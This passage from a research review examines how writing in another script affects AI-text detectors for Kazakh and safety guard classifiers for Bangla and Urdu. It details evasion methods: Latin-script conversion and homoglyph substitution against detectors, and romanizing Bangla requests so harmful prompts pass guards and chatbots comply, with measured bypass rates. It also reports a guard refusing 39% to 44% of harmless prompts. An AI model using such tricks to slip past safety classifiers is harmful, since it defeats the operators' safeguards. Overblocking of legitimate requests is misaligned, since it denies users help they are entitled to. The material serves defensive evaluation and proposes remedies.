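Ozaman tested three kinds of detector:

- Fine-tuned detectors start from a general language model, which the developer then trains on labeled human and machine passages. Ozaman built them from two multilingual models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R.
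- Zero-shot detectors need no labeled examples. They use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, since machine text tends to be more predictable. One of them, Binoculars, compares the readings of two related models.
- Five public detectors, all trained on English, are what a university without a Kazakh tool could download today.

Ozaman set the 1% threshold for the fine-tuned detectors using 391 human passages on topics the detectors had not seen in training. One percent of 391 is about four passages, so the threshold depends on a few unusual texts. Ozaman calculates that a threshold set this way could flag between 0.4% and 2.6% of human writing. mDeBERTa flagged 0.8% of new human passages and caught 98.8% of the text from the four AI systems whose output it had trained on.

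### What the two attacks did

For the script test, Ozaman used a program to convert 503 human and 398 machine passages into the 2021 alphabet. For the homoglyph test, Ozaman replaced 10% of the eligible Cyrillic letters in 409 machine passages with Latin look-alikes. The thresholds stayed the same throughout.

| Detector | Latin-script machine text caught | Machine text caught before homoglyphs | Machine text caught after homoglyphs |
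|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 0.0% | 99.0% | 63.3% |
| XLM-R | 0.0% | 99.3% | 27.1% |
| Binoculars, using Google's Gemma 4 models | 0.0% | 49.1% | 12.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (zero-shot), using a Kazakh-adapted model | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

Of the 20 detectors that Ozaman ran without any script handling, 17 caught at most 0.5% of the Latin machine text. That count overstates the effect of the script, because most of the 20 barely worked in Cyrillic. With thresholds set for Kazakh, none of the five public detectors caught more than 1.3% of machine passages, so their detection rates could hardly fall. Only four of the 20 caught more than a fifth of the Cyrillic text from familiar AI systems: two versions of mDeBERTa, XLM-R, and Binoculars with Gemma 4. mDeBERTa and XLM-R fell from about 99% to zero, which is much better evidence that the script caused the misses.

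The two attacks also differ in how many letters they change. Conversion replaces every letter, whereas the homoglyph test replaced a minority of them and used only one replacement rate. A homoglyph attack that replaced more letters might have worked as well as the script switch.

*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) found that Binoculars also fails on English text with homoglyphs, missing 97.9% of machine text after an attack. The zero-shot detector that the paper proposes missed only 0.6% under the same attack. This detector also relies on predictability, comparing how predictable a text is before and after shuffling, so not every detector that relies on predictability has this weakness.

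### Why the direction of the error matters

An unfamiliar script helps an evader only if it lowers the detector's scores. If it raises them, the detector flags the evader along with everyone else who writes in that script.

To see which of these happened, it helps to separate a detector's ranking from its threshold. Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Leaving ties aside, it's the probability that a randomly chosen machine passage scores higher than a randomly chosen human one:

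AUROC = P(s(machine) > s(human))

A value of 1 means that every machine passage outranks every human one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The threshold doesn't enter into it. The invented scores below show how much difference that makes, with a detector that flags anything at 0.9 or above:

| Case | Human scores | Machine scores | AUROC | Humans flagged | Machine texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
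| Familiar script | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New script, all scores fall | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| New script, human scores rise | 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New script, low scores and scrambled order | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.33 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

XLM-R's results resemble the case in which all scores fall. Its AUROC on Latin-script text was 0.875, so it still separated human from machine text fairly well, but every machine passage scored below the threshold. A new threshold, set on human writing in Latin script, might detect some of those passages.

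A new threshold would do little to help mDeBERTa. Its AUROC dropped from 0.998 in Cyrillic to 0.384 in Latin script, so the human passage got the higher "machine" score in about 62% of human–machine pairs. Any threshold low enough to catch much of the machine text would flag even more of the human text. Inverting the scores would raise the AUROC only to 0.616, which is still poor.

Two features of the training data may explain why the scores fell rather than rose, though Ozaman tested neither explanation. Latin letters appeared inside Cyrillic words in 5.2% of human passages but only 1.7% of machine outputs, and Ozaman discarded machine outputs that mixed scripts within a word. mDeBERTa may therefore have learned to associate Latin letters with human writers. Machine-written Kazakh also used more of the letters found in Kazakh but not in Russian, such as қ and ң, which the conversion removes.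 The English detector that Wolff and Wolff attacked in 2020 erred in the same direction, classifying text as human when it didn't resemble its machine-written examples.

Other detectors went the opposite way. The three of the 20 that caught more than 0.5% of the Latin machine text did so only by also flagging between 15% and 85% of the Latin human text. And for the five public detectors, ordinary Cyrillic Kazakh is itself unfamiliar, because their developers trained them on English. At their default thresholds, they disagreed wildly about it:

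| Public detector | Human passages flagged | Same test on 50-word human excerpts | Machine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 82.0% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 87.6% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI (for GPT-2 output) | 11.8% | 9.9% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

HC3 would let any Kazakh text through. TMR flagged human writing more often than machine writing, and if 5% of submissions were machine-written, 97% of the texts it flagged would be human-written. Text length can also affect whether a detector flags most texts or few. TMR flagged most full passages and few short excerpts, and Fakespot did the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the detector therefore can't rely on switching scripts to evade it. A detector like TMR could flag unfamiliar writing when it would have passed ordinary writing.

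### Converting everything back to Cyrillic

Ozaman's simplest fix is script canonicalization, converting all text to one script before classifying it. Rules convert the 2021 Latin letters back to Cyrillic and replace any Latin look-alikes inside Cyrillic words with Cyrillic letters. Creanga and Dinu fixed their English detector in much the same way, but converted to Latin letters instead.

With the same mDeBERTa detector and threshold, canonicalization raised the share of AI text caught from 0.0% to 99.0% on Latin text and from 63.3% to 99.0% on text with homoglyphs. The detector flagged 0.4% of canonicalized human text. Canonicalization also raised Binoculars' AUROC on Latin text from 0.346 to 0.917.

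Training on both scripts also works. Ozaman converted a quarter of the training passages to Latin script and added homoglyphs to a fifth. The retrained mDeBERTa caught 98.2% of Latin machine text without any conversion, and 99.7% with it. But the retraining had a side effect on short texts, as this table of successive versions shows:

| Version of the detector | Human passages flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Latin machine text caught | Homoglyph machine text caught |
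|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa with a 1% threshold | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| + canonicalization | 0.8% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| + training on both scripts and homoglyphs | 0.8% | 5.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| + training on human texts cut to machine-like lengths | 1.9% | 3.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| + separate thresholds for short texts | 1.9% | 1.3% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| + Binoculars as a second detector (AINA-KK-Det) | 0.9% | 1.0% | 85.2% | 84.1% |

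The last row shows the detector that Ozaman released. It flags a text if either mDeBERTa or Binoculars scores it high enough, so keeping the combined false positive rate near 1% required a stricter threshold for mDeBERTa. This reduced detection on Latin text by about 14 percentage points. The share of KazLLM's output that the detector caught rose from 45.9% to 57.6%, but Ozaman considers that gain unproven because the test included only 85 KazLLM passages. Ozaman also compared versions on the test data before choosing one, so the final figures may be slightly too favorable. On the development data, which none of the versions had trained on, the detector flagged 1.5% of human passages.

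If the two attacks are the only concern, canonicalization alone provides nearly all of the benefit, requires no retraining, and adds no false flags on short texts.

### Why not just flag the homoglyphs?

A Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word is a good reason for suspicion. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents a detector that explains its verdicts. In one example, the detector rates an English sentence 86% likely to be AI-written, largely because it contains Cyrillic and Greek letters that look like Latin ones. The explanation describes one word containing such letters as "not normal human typing".

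In Kazakh, Latin letters inside Cyrillic words often come from normal human typing. They appear in 5.2% of human passages, mostly as a Latin "i" where the Kazakh "і" should be. Keyboards may be part of the reason, since the Russian layout has no "і" and the usual Kazakh layout puts it among the number keys. A rule that flagged every such passage would have a false positive rate about five times the 1% target.

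Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written, and honest students produce stray Latin letters at the same 5.2% rate. The rule would flag about 49 honest students. Even if all 50 cheaters used homoglyphs, roughly half of the accusations would be false. If the cheaters used unaltered AI output, the rule would catch about one of the 50.

Counting the look-alike letters might work better, because an attack on 10% of the eligible letters probably leaves many more of them in a text than a typing habit does. Ozaman didn't test this, and an evader could respond by replacing fewer letters.

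Folding avoids the problem because it corrects the letters without flagging the text. mDeBERTa flagged none of the 103 human test passages with natural homoglyphs, either before or after folding.

Stray look-alikes may become more common if the two alphabets come into use side by side. Uzbekistan is partway through its own move from Cyrillic to Latin. Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026), in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, found that when software read scanned documents there, pages that used both scripts had nearly five times the density of homoglyph errors found on single-script pages. These errors come from scanning software rather than typists, but a detector that reads a scanned essay would still receive them.

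### How far the result reaches

A program converted all the Latin text in Ozaman's test from Cyrillic, and the fix applies nearly the same rules in reverse. Converting the 901 test passages to Latin and back restored 96.1% of the words exactly. Most of the errors must come from letters that the 2021 alphabet merges, such as и and й, which both become "i". The canonicalized passages were therefore almost identical to the originals, of which mDeBERTa already caught about 99%. The 99.0% result shows that the damage is reversible when the defender knows the conversion rules, but not how the detector would handle Latin text that people typed themselves.

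The test is fairly realistic for a student who pastes chatbot output into a converter, because that student's text would also come from a program. But the converter might use a different alphabet. The word бір ("one") is "bır" in the 2021 alphabet but "bir" in the 2018 one, and the 2021 rules would turn "bir" into "бир", a misspelling. Ozaman tested neither the 2017 nor the 2018 alphabet. The letters still in dispute include ı and i, so a finished alphabet could require new rules. For now, a lecturer would also notice at once that an essay was in Latin script, whereas a few homoglyphs would be invisible.

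Much less is known about honest people who type Kazakh in Latin letters. *KazSAnDRA* (2024), a collection of customer reviews in Kazakh, has 2,617 written mostly in Latin characters and about 170,000 written mostly in Cyrillic. Informal writers don't have to follow any official alphabet. Someone might type жақсы ("good") as "zhaksy", which the 2021 rules would convert to "зхаксы", a word that doesn't exist. A detector's false positive rate on such text could be well above or below 1%, and Ozaman's data can't show which.

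Other benchmarks have the same gap. *KazakhOCR* (2026), a test of how well AI models read Kazakh in images, took its Cyrillic and Arabic-script passages from real sources but made its Latin ones by converting Cyrillic Wikipedia text.

*KazSAnDRA* also contains informal reviews that replace the special Kazakh letters with Russian ones, as in "жаксы" for "жақсы". Ozaman's script canonicalization would leave that spelling unchanged because all its letters are ordinary Cyrillic.

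## Romanized Bangla and the classifiers that guard chatbots

A guard model checks each request before a chatbot answers it. If the guard misses a request, the chatbot can give an answer the operator wanted to block. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested in October 2026 whether the script of a request affects whether it gets past the guard. The test used Bangla (also called Bengali), which has roughly 250 million speakers. Online, people write it in its own script, in Latin letters, and mixed with other languages.

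### One request in three forms

The BanglaShield dataset has 10,245 prompts (messages to a chatbot) from six existing collections. Each prompt appears in three forms. One harmless prompt comes from a customer who is unhappy with a product's durability. Its last three words ask how to request help:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Bangla script | কীভাবে সহায়তা চাইব? |
| Romanized | kibhabe sohayota chaibo? |
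| Code-mixed | কীভাবে for চাইব? |

A translation model romanized the text, with instructions to change only the script. To make the code-mixed form, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones without checking the grammar. In the example, it put "for" where the Bangla has "help".

Every prompt has one of four labels. "Offensive" prompts contain insults or discrimination but don't ask for harmful help. "Harmful" prompts ask for help with something of low or medium risk, and "Severe" prompts ask for help with something high-risk. The rest are "Safe". The paired test set has 2,049 prompts in each form, of which 698 are Safe and 1,351 are unsafe (any of the other three labels).

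Kabir and colleagues score classifiers by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. F1, also used in the hate-speech tests described earlier, is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of prompts given a label that deserve it and R is the share of prompts deserving the label that get it. Macro-F1 is reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. A classifier that labeled every test prompt Safe would score 12.7.

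### How much more gets through in Latin letters

Six general-purpose language models chose among the four labels, and three guard models answered only "safe" or "unsafe". The table shows the unsafe-as-safe rate, the share of unsafe prompts that each one labeled safe:

| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
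| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| TigerLLM (built for Bangla) | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| *Mean of the six language models* | *47.0%* | *49.1%* | *63.4%* |
| PolyGuard (guard model) | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard (guard model) | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

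The language models were poor at this even in Bangla script, with a mean macro-F1 of 38.4, and romanization lowered it to 30.7. Command A+ scored 17.1 on romanized prompts, not far above the 12.7 it would have scored by labeling every prompt Safe. Gemma 4 was the only one of the six whose macro-F1 didn't change significantly. None of the six was among the strongest models available in October 2026, so newer ones may do better.

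The code-mixed column helps separate the effect of script from that of vocabulary. Code-mixing replaced two words in five and raised the mean rate by 2.1 percentage points, while romanization raised it by 16.4 without replacing any words. However, most words in the code-mixed prompts were still in Bangla letters, so much of the text was still familiar to the model.

Out of 1,000 unsafe prompts, PolyGuard missed 327 in Bangla script and 604 in Latin letters. Romanization must therefore have let through at least 277 (41%) of the 673 prompts it caught in Bangla script. For Command A+, the figure is at least 76%. The true shares could be higher, because some prompts missed in Bangla script may have been caught in Latin letters.

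*PolyGuard* (2025) lists 17 training languages for its guard, including Hindi but not Bangla, yet the guard still caught two-thirds of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script. IndicGuard was trained on Bangla data that Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) produced with Google Translate, but *IndicGuard* describes no romanized version of that data. The two guards did about equally badly on Bangla in Latin letters, so training on Bangla script gave IndicGuard little protection.

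### Why Llama Guard 3 seems to improve

Llama Guard 3 missed fewer unsafe prompts in Latin letters than in Bangla script. The reason is that it flagged more of nearly everything:

| Prompts | Flagged in Bangla script | Flagged when romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| Offensive | 26.8% | 30.3% |
| Harmful | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Severe | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The largest increase was among Safe prompts, and the guard caught no more of the Severe ones. Its overall accuracy at telling safe from unsafe fell from 61.9% to 59.1%. Out of 1,000 safe prompts, it would block about 10 if they were written in Bangla script and 198 if they were written in Latin letters. Similarly, a few of the Kazakh AI-text detectors caught machine-written Latin text only by also flagging a lot of human writing.

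Microsoft's catalog page for Llama Guard 3 8B lists eight supported languages, and Bengali isn't one of them. Kabir and colleagues don't explain why romanized Bangla triggers the model. An operator who looked only at how often it labels unsafe prompts as safe would conclude that romanization made it safer, so an evaluation also has to report how many safe prompts a guard flags.

### The same classifier, trained on different scripts

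To find out why classifiers fail on romanized text, Kabir and colleagues trained their own, also called BanglaShield. They started from MuRIL, a Google language model for English and 16 Indian languages, and trained separate versions on the same 7,172 prompts in Bangla script, in code-mixed form and in Latin letters. The full BanglaShield classifier trained on all three forms together. The table gives each version's macro-F1:

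| Test prompts | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The version trained on Bangla script scored 39.4 on romanized prompts, while the version trained on romanized prompts scored 80.2 on the same test. Both used the same starting model, requests and labels. Romanized Bangla therefore contains enough information to classify most of the prompts, and the first version failed because it had never learned to classify romanized text.

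The version trained on romanized text failed almost as badly on Bangla script, so neither script is simply harder to classify. Evaders could get past a guard trained only on romanized text by writing in Bangla script.

Training on all three forms didn't lower the score on Bangla script, and it raised the romanized score from 80.2 to 84.4. That version had three times as many training examples, though, so the gain may not come from the variety of scripts. Kabir and colleagues also trained the full classifier only once, so a difference of a few points could partly be chance, but the 41-point gap between 39.4 and 80.2 is far too large to be chance.

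All the romanized text in this experiment came from a program. But Das, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Bengali*, had found the same failure in text that people typed themselves. They collected about 5,000 tweets in Bangla script and 5,000 in Latin letters, and native speakers labeled each as hateful, offensive or normal. They too used MuRIL:

| Training tweets | Macro-F1 on romanized tweets |
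|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 26.9 |
| Bangla script, then 32 romanized tweets per label | 50.7 |
| Bangla script, then 64 per label | 67.1 |
| Bangla script, then 128 per label | 75.1 |
| Romanized only | 78.8 |
| Both scripts together | 80.0 |

The version trained only on Bangla script was close to useless on romanized tweets, since a classifier that labeled every one normal would score about 22. Adding just 384 romanized tweets to the training data (128 for each of three labels) recovered most of the loss. The version trained on both scripts also did well on Bangla-script tweets, scoring 80.8.

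The two sets contain different tweets, and the romanized ones often include English, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of script as well as a paired test would. The two studies make up for each other's main weakness, since Kabir and colleagues had matched texts but artificial spelling, and Das and colleagues had natural spelling but unmatched texts.

### Tokens and earlier training

An earlier Bangla study blamed the tokenizer. Haider, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of LLMs to Transliteration Perturbations in Bangla*, romanized parts of Bangla texts, so that each text mixed the two scripts. They converted random words, random sentences, or the words that most influenced a Bangla model called BanglaBERT, with the rate set to 20% in each case. These are the macro-F1 scores for detecting hate speech:

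| Model | Unchanged text | Random words | Influential words | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT | 91.5 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.8 | 80.9 | 76.9 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.5 | 85.9 | 84.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.2 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 62.6 |

Targeting the most influential words, a crafted attack, did less damage here than converting whole sentences at random. Llama 3's score rose by more than nine points when sentences changed script, so small differences in this table mean little.

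BanglaBERT scored highest on unchanged text and lost the most. Kabir and colleagues found something similar with whole messages. Their classifier trained on Bangla script scored far higher on that script than any general language model, but it lost 48 points on romanized text, while the language models lost an average of 8. Specialized training seems to make a classifier depend heavily on the script it trained on, although the language models also had less room to fall because their scores started lower.

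Haider and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that tokenizers trained mostly on one script split text in another into too many tokens or into rare ones. The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. According to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, romanized Bengali takes 0.96 times as many tokens as Bengali script with GPT-4.1 mini's tokenizer, yet the model's unsafe-as-safe rate rose by more than nine points. Rare tokens could still matter, but all the versions in the cross-training experiment started from MuRIL and used the same tokenizer, and they still ranged from 39.4 to 84.4 on the same romanized prompts.

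Another possible cause is the scarcity of romanized Bengali in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of general text before any task-specific training. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually filter web pages with language-identification software and discard text that the software identifies with low confidence. Romanized South Asian languages are hard to tell apart, so this filter removes much of their text. Developers may then train new language identifiers on the filtered collections, which repeats the problem. The cleaned portion of MADLAD-400, a large public web collection, has only 12,000 sentences of romanized Bengali, compared with 1.2 million of romanized Hindi. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) also reports that no large, well-organized collection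 captures how people spell these languages in Latin letters.

MuRIL is a good test of whether more exposure to romanized text would help, because its developers deliberately included such text in its pretraining data. *MuRIL* (Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) lists about 27 million tokens of romanized Bengali, compared with about 400 million in Bengali script. Much of the romanized text was paired with the same text in the original script.

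Pretraining on romanized text helped on some tasks. Khanuja and colleagues trained MuRIL on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it in Hindi. It got 70.7% right in Devanagari and 68.2% in romanized Hindi. A similar model without the romanized pretraining got 39.6% on the romanized version, where guessing would get about a third right. But MuRIL still failed when Kabir's and Das's teams trained it on Bangla script and tested it on Latin script. Seeing romanized text in pretraining probably makes it easier to learn, but the classifier's own training still has to include it.

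Nobody can check this for most of the commercial models, because their developers don't publish the training data. Exposure to romanized text may be growing anyway. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes using Gemma 4 31B, the model that did best on romanized prompts in Kabir's test, to romanize text in 12 Indian languages for pretraining other models. Gemma 4 31B's stability in that test may be partly due to the program that romanized the prompts, which was also based on a Gemma model. This can't be an advantage for all Gemma models, though, because IndicGuard, built on Gemma 3, got much worse.

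### When the chatbot can't read the request either

An evader needs more than a guard that misses the request. The chatbot also has to understand it. Kabir and colleagues sent the unsafe prompts to the six language models and measured how often each complied with the Harmful and Severe ones. They then calculated what would have happened with IndicGuard as a filter in front:

| Chatbot | No guard: Bangla script | No guard: romanized | IndicGuard: Bangla script | IndicGuard: romanized |
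|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 17.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 16.5% | 27.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 14.7% | 20.7% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 16.2% | 15.6% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 16.8% | 10.6% |

With GPT-4.1 mini behind the guard, romanization nearly doubled the share of harmful requests that the chatbot helped with. The guard let more of them through, and the chatbot could process them well enough to comply.

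Command A+ did the reverse, labeling 87.8% of unsafe romanized prompts Safe but complying with far fewer harmful ones than in Bangla script. If it had refused because it recognized the harm, it should have labeled more of them unsafe. Kabir and colleagues conclude that Command A+ and TigerLLM don't understand the romanized text. Their main evidence comes from the Offensive prompts, which usually call for a useful answer. Command A+ responded appropriately to 71.0% of these in Bangla script but only 25.2% in Latin letters.

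The responses to Harmful and Severe prompts support this reading. Command A+ complied less often when the prompts were romanized, but the judges also rated fewer of its responses as appropriate (generally meaning refusals). At least an eighth of its responses to romanized prompts were neither compliant nor appropriate, as one would expect if the model were answering a different question. Spelling may cause part of the confusion, because Bangla's long and short vowels, and several of its "s"-like consonants, look the same once romanized. Kabir and colleagues saw models misread requests entirely.

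None of this directly tests comprehension, as asking the model to translate each request back would. The compliance figures are also less reliable than the rest. Two language models judged each response, but they agreed on whether it complied only 48.2% of the time, so a third model settled many cases. The first two agreed 81.9% of the time on whether a response was appropriate.

### How far training on several scripts helps

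The full BanglaShield classifier labeled at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form as Safe. For romanized prompts, the rate was 0.4%, compared with 60.4% for PolyGuard, but this comparison overstates BanglaShield's advantage for several reasons.

BanglaShield's training and test prompts came from the same six collections. Three of the six supply no Safe test prompts, and 576 of the 698 Safe ones are product complaints that a program turned into customer questions using templates. BanglaShield classified all 576 correctly. It may have learned to recognize the templates, which would help it very little with real users. Kabir and colleagues report no test on prompts from an outside source.

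The labels also came from rules based on each collection's own categories, and nobody checked the prompts one by one. For instance, every prompt in one collection's "Mental Health" category was labeled Harmful. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026), which draws on some of the same collections, treats a question about coping with a negative friend as sensitive but deserving a helpful answer. BanglaShield could learn the labeling rules from its training data, while the language models received only the names of the four labels, so some of the language models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. This affects the overall scores more than it affects the change in scores between scripts, because each prompt keeps its label in every form.

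The romanized spelling is the biggest uncertainty for real use. One program romanized all the training and test text, and nobody checked its output by hand. In a related task, Benton and colleagues report that a language identifier trained on automatically romanized text was 96.0% accurate on test sentences romanized by the same program, but only 80.4% accurate on the same sentences romanized by people. BanglaShield's 84.4 could drop similarly on text romanized by people.

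Benton and colleagues also tested a remedy by varying the spelling in the training text. They sampled each word's spelling from a romanization program's eight best options instead of always using the top one. A simple classifier trained only on this text reached an F1 of 85.4 on sentences that people had romanized, compared with 74.7 for the best earlier system. The method needs no new human-written data, but no one has yet tried it with BanglaShield.

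Hassan and Hossain trained a much simpler guard on six forms of Bangla, including romanized, code-mixed, misspelled and dialect text. It caught 88.5% of unsafe test prompts, compared with 55.2% for Qwen3Guard and 41.7% for a guard from Nvidia. They don't break down the other two guards' results by form, so we can't tell how much romanization affected those scores. With their own guard in front of TigerLLM's smallest version, 3 of 41 unsafe prompts got through in standard Bangla script and the same number in Latin letters. This fits the idea that training on both scripts closes the gap between them, but the sample is tiny, and the romanized text was generated by simple rules.

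This guard also blocked many harmless requests, because it stops any prompt it cannot classify confidently. In front of the four chatbots tested, it caused refusals for 39% to 44% of the prompts that deserved an answer. The refusal rate was 27% to 40% for romanized prompts and 61% to 73% for prompts in regional dialects, even though the training data included both.

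## Urdu hate speech and how to isolate the effect of script

Kabir and colleagues could attribute many of the guards' misses to script because every Bangla request in *BanglaShield* appeared in both scripts. In *Unseen Harm* (August 2026), Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift draw a similar conclusion about Urdu hate speech without such pairs. They had five language models label posts in the original Urdu and again in English translation, and report that 15.9% to 31.6% of the labels changed "depending purely on script". Translation also changes a post's language and wording, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from script.

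### Two ways to write Urdu

Urdu's formal script is a version of the Perso-Arabic alphabet, usually in a flowing style called Nastaliq, which runs from right to left. TIME explains that Nastaliq is hard to digitize because each letter's shape depends on the next one. Online, many people type Roman Urdu, which uses Latin letters. Khan and Akter (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms*, give a sentence about a salary in both forms. Part of it reads:

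| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Nastaliq | میرے اخراجات کے مقابلے میں اونٹ کے منہ میں زیرہ |
| Roman Urdu | mere kharchon ke muqablay mein oont ke munh mein zeera |
| Literal meaning | next to my expenses, a cumin seed in a camel's mouth |

*How, When, and Why Hindi-Urdu Speakers Use the Roman Script* (2026), a University of Washington dissertation, reports that most of its participants use Latin letters, generally because they find them easier or more socially acceptable, though many people who write this way have a low opinion of it. The mix of scripts in social media data depends on how researchers collect the posts. *MUTEX* (2026) describes a collection of toxic Urdu posts in which about 18% of the text is Roman Urdu.

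### Five models label Urdu posts and their translations

Kara-Isitt and colleagues tested models on about 4,400 posts from five Urdu datasets. Each model labeled a post as hate, offensive or normal, translated it into English, and then labeled its own translation. "Label instability" is the share of posts whose two labels differ. "Missed-in-Urdu" is the share that the model labeled normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English.

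| Model | Label instability | Missed-in-Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The two small open-weight models were clearly less consistent than the other three. But most of the label changes weren't cases where a model missed a harmful post in Urdu. For GPT-4o, 18.0% of labels changed, and only 2.4% went from normal in Urdu to harmful in English. In the rest, the model either switched between "hate" and "offensive", which may make no difference to a platform that removes both, or flagged the post in Urdu and passed it in English. That last kind of change was especially common with the open-weight models. Their translations may have softened the posts, or the models may flag too much Urdu, but neither would help someone evade a filter by writing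 in Urdu.

Missed-in-Urdu is also calculated as if the English label were always right. The figure includes harmless posts that a model wrongly flags in translation, and it leaves out hateful posts that the model passes in both languages. Many posts could be left out this way, since human annotators labeled 1,216 posts as hate that all five models called normal in the original. Nobody has reviewed those posts, and Kara-Isitt and colleagues suspect that some of the human labels are wrong.

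### What changed besides the script

Two of the five Urdu datasets, containing 1,824 of the 4,396 posts (41%), were already in Latin letters. Translating those posts into English does not change the script, so any label that changed must have changed for another reason.

A smaller check points the same way. Kara-Isitt and colleagues took 125 posts and replaced the models' own translations with ones from Google Translate and from NLLB, an open translation model. The table shows label instability with each translator:

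| Model | Own translation | Google Translate | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 12.0% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 15.2% | 24.0% |

They conclude that having each model translate its own input didn't inflate the main results much, because Google's translations gave similar rates. That seems right, but the NLLB column is a problem for the claim about script. Every column used the same Urdu posts and translations in Latin letters, yet changing the translator could double the instability.

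Gemini gave Google's and NLLB's English translations of a post different labels 23.2% of the time, and Claude did so 13.6% of the time. For both models, these labels differed more often than the labels for the Urdu original and the model's own translation. With only 125 posts, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance, but wording and translation errors can clearly change labels at this rate without any change of script.

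The study's control doesn't help to separate these causes because it used English posts, which needed no translation, so the instability was zero by construction. Rewording the English posts, or using posts translated from another Latin-script language, would have shown how often labels change when the script stays the same. The significance tests can show that the labels shifted, but not why.

### No post appears in both scripts

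None of the study's data pair a Nastaliq text with a Roman version of the same text. Kara-Isitt and colleagues describe one dataset, HS-RU-20, as providing Roman equivalents of Nastaliq originals, but its tweets were written in Roman Urdu and have no Nastaliq originals. Khan, Shahzad and Malik (2021) explain in *Hate-Speech Detection in Roman-Urdu* that they created the dataset by collecting nearly 100,000 tweets from South Asia and picking out by hand the ones written in Roman Urdu.

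The two Latin-letter datasets had the lowest instability of the five for every model, and Kara-Isitt and colleagues tentatively suggest that Latin letters narrow the gap with English. But the posts differ in more than script, because one of the two datasets mixes Urdu with English, which leaves a translator less to change. That dataset was also originally labeled for emotions, not hate. Low instability also doesn't mean the models labeled the posts correctly, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

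Comparing a model's scores on Roman Urdu and Urdu-script comments doesn't isolate the effect of script unless both sets contain the same comments. In Maab, Haider and Yamagishi (2026), *Prompt-driven Detection of Offensive Urdu Language using Large Language Models*, GPT-4 had almost the same F1 on a Roman Urdu set (85.95) as on an Urdu-script set (86.34), while a classifier trained for the task scored 92.53 on the Roman set and only 77.97 on the Urdu-script set. The two sets contain different comments, so one may be easier for some models, and neither GPT-4's similar scores nor the classifier's gap shows whether script has an effect.

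Khan and Akter paired the scripts, with 2,000 sentences in each, but they tested translation, not moderation. Gemini 3's translations into English scored 0.77 from Nastaliq and 0.70 from Roman Urdu on XCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1. NLLB did far worse on Roman Urdu than on Nastaliq. Its score for matching the character sequences of a reference translation fell from 21.14 to 9.65. If the 125 posts in the hate-speech check included Roman Urdu, this drop may partly explain why NLLB's translations changed so many labels.

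### From a changed score to a changed action

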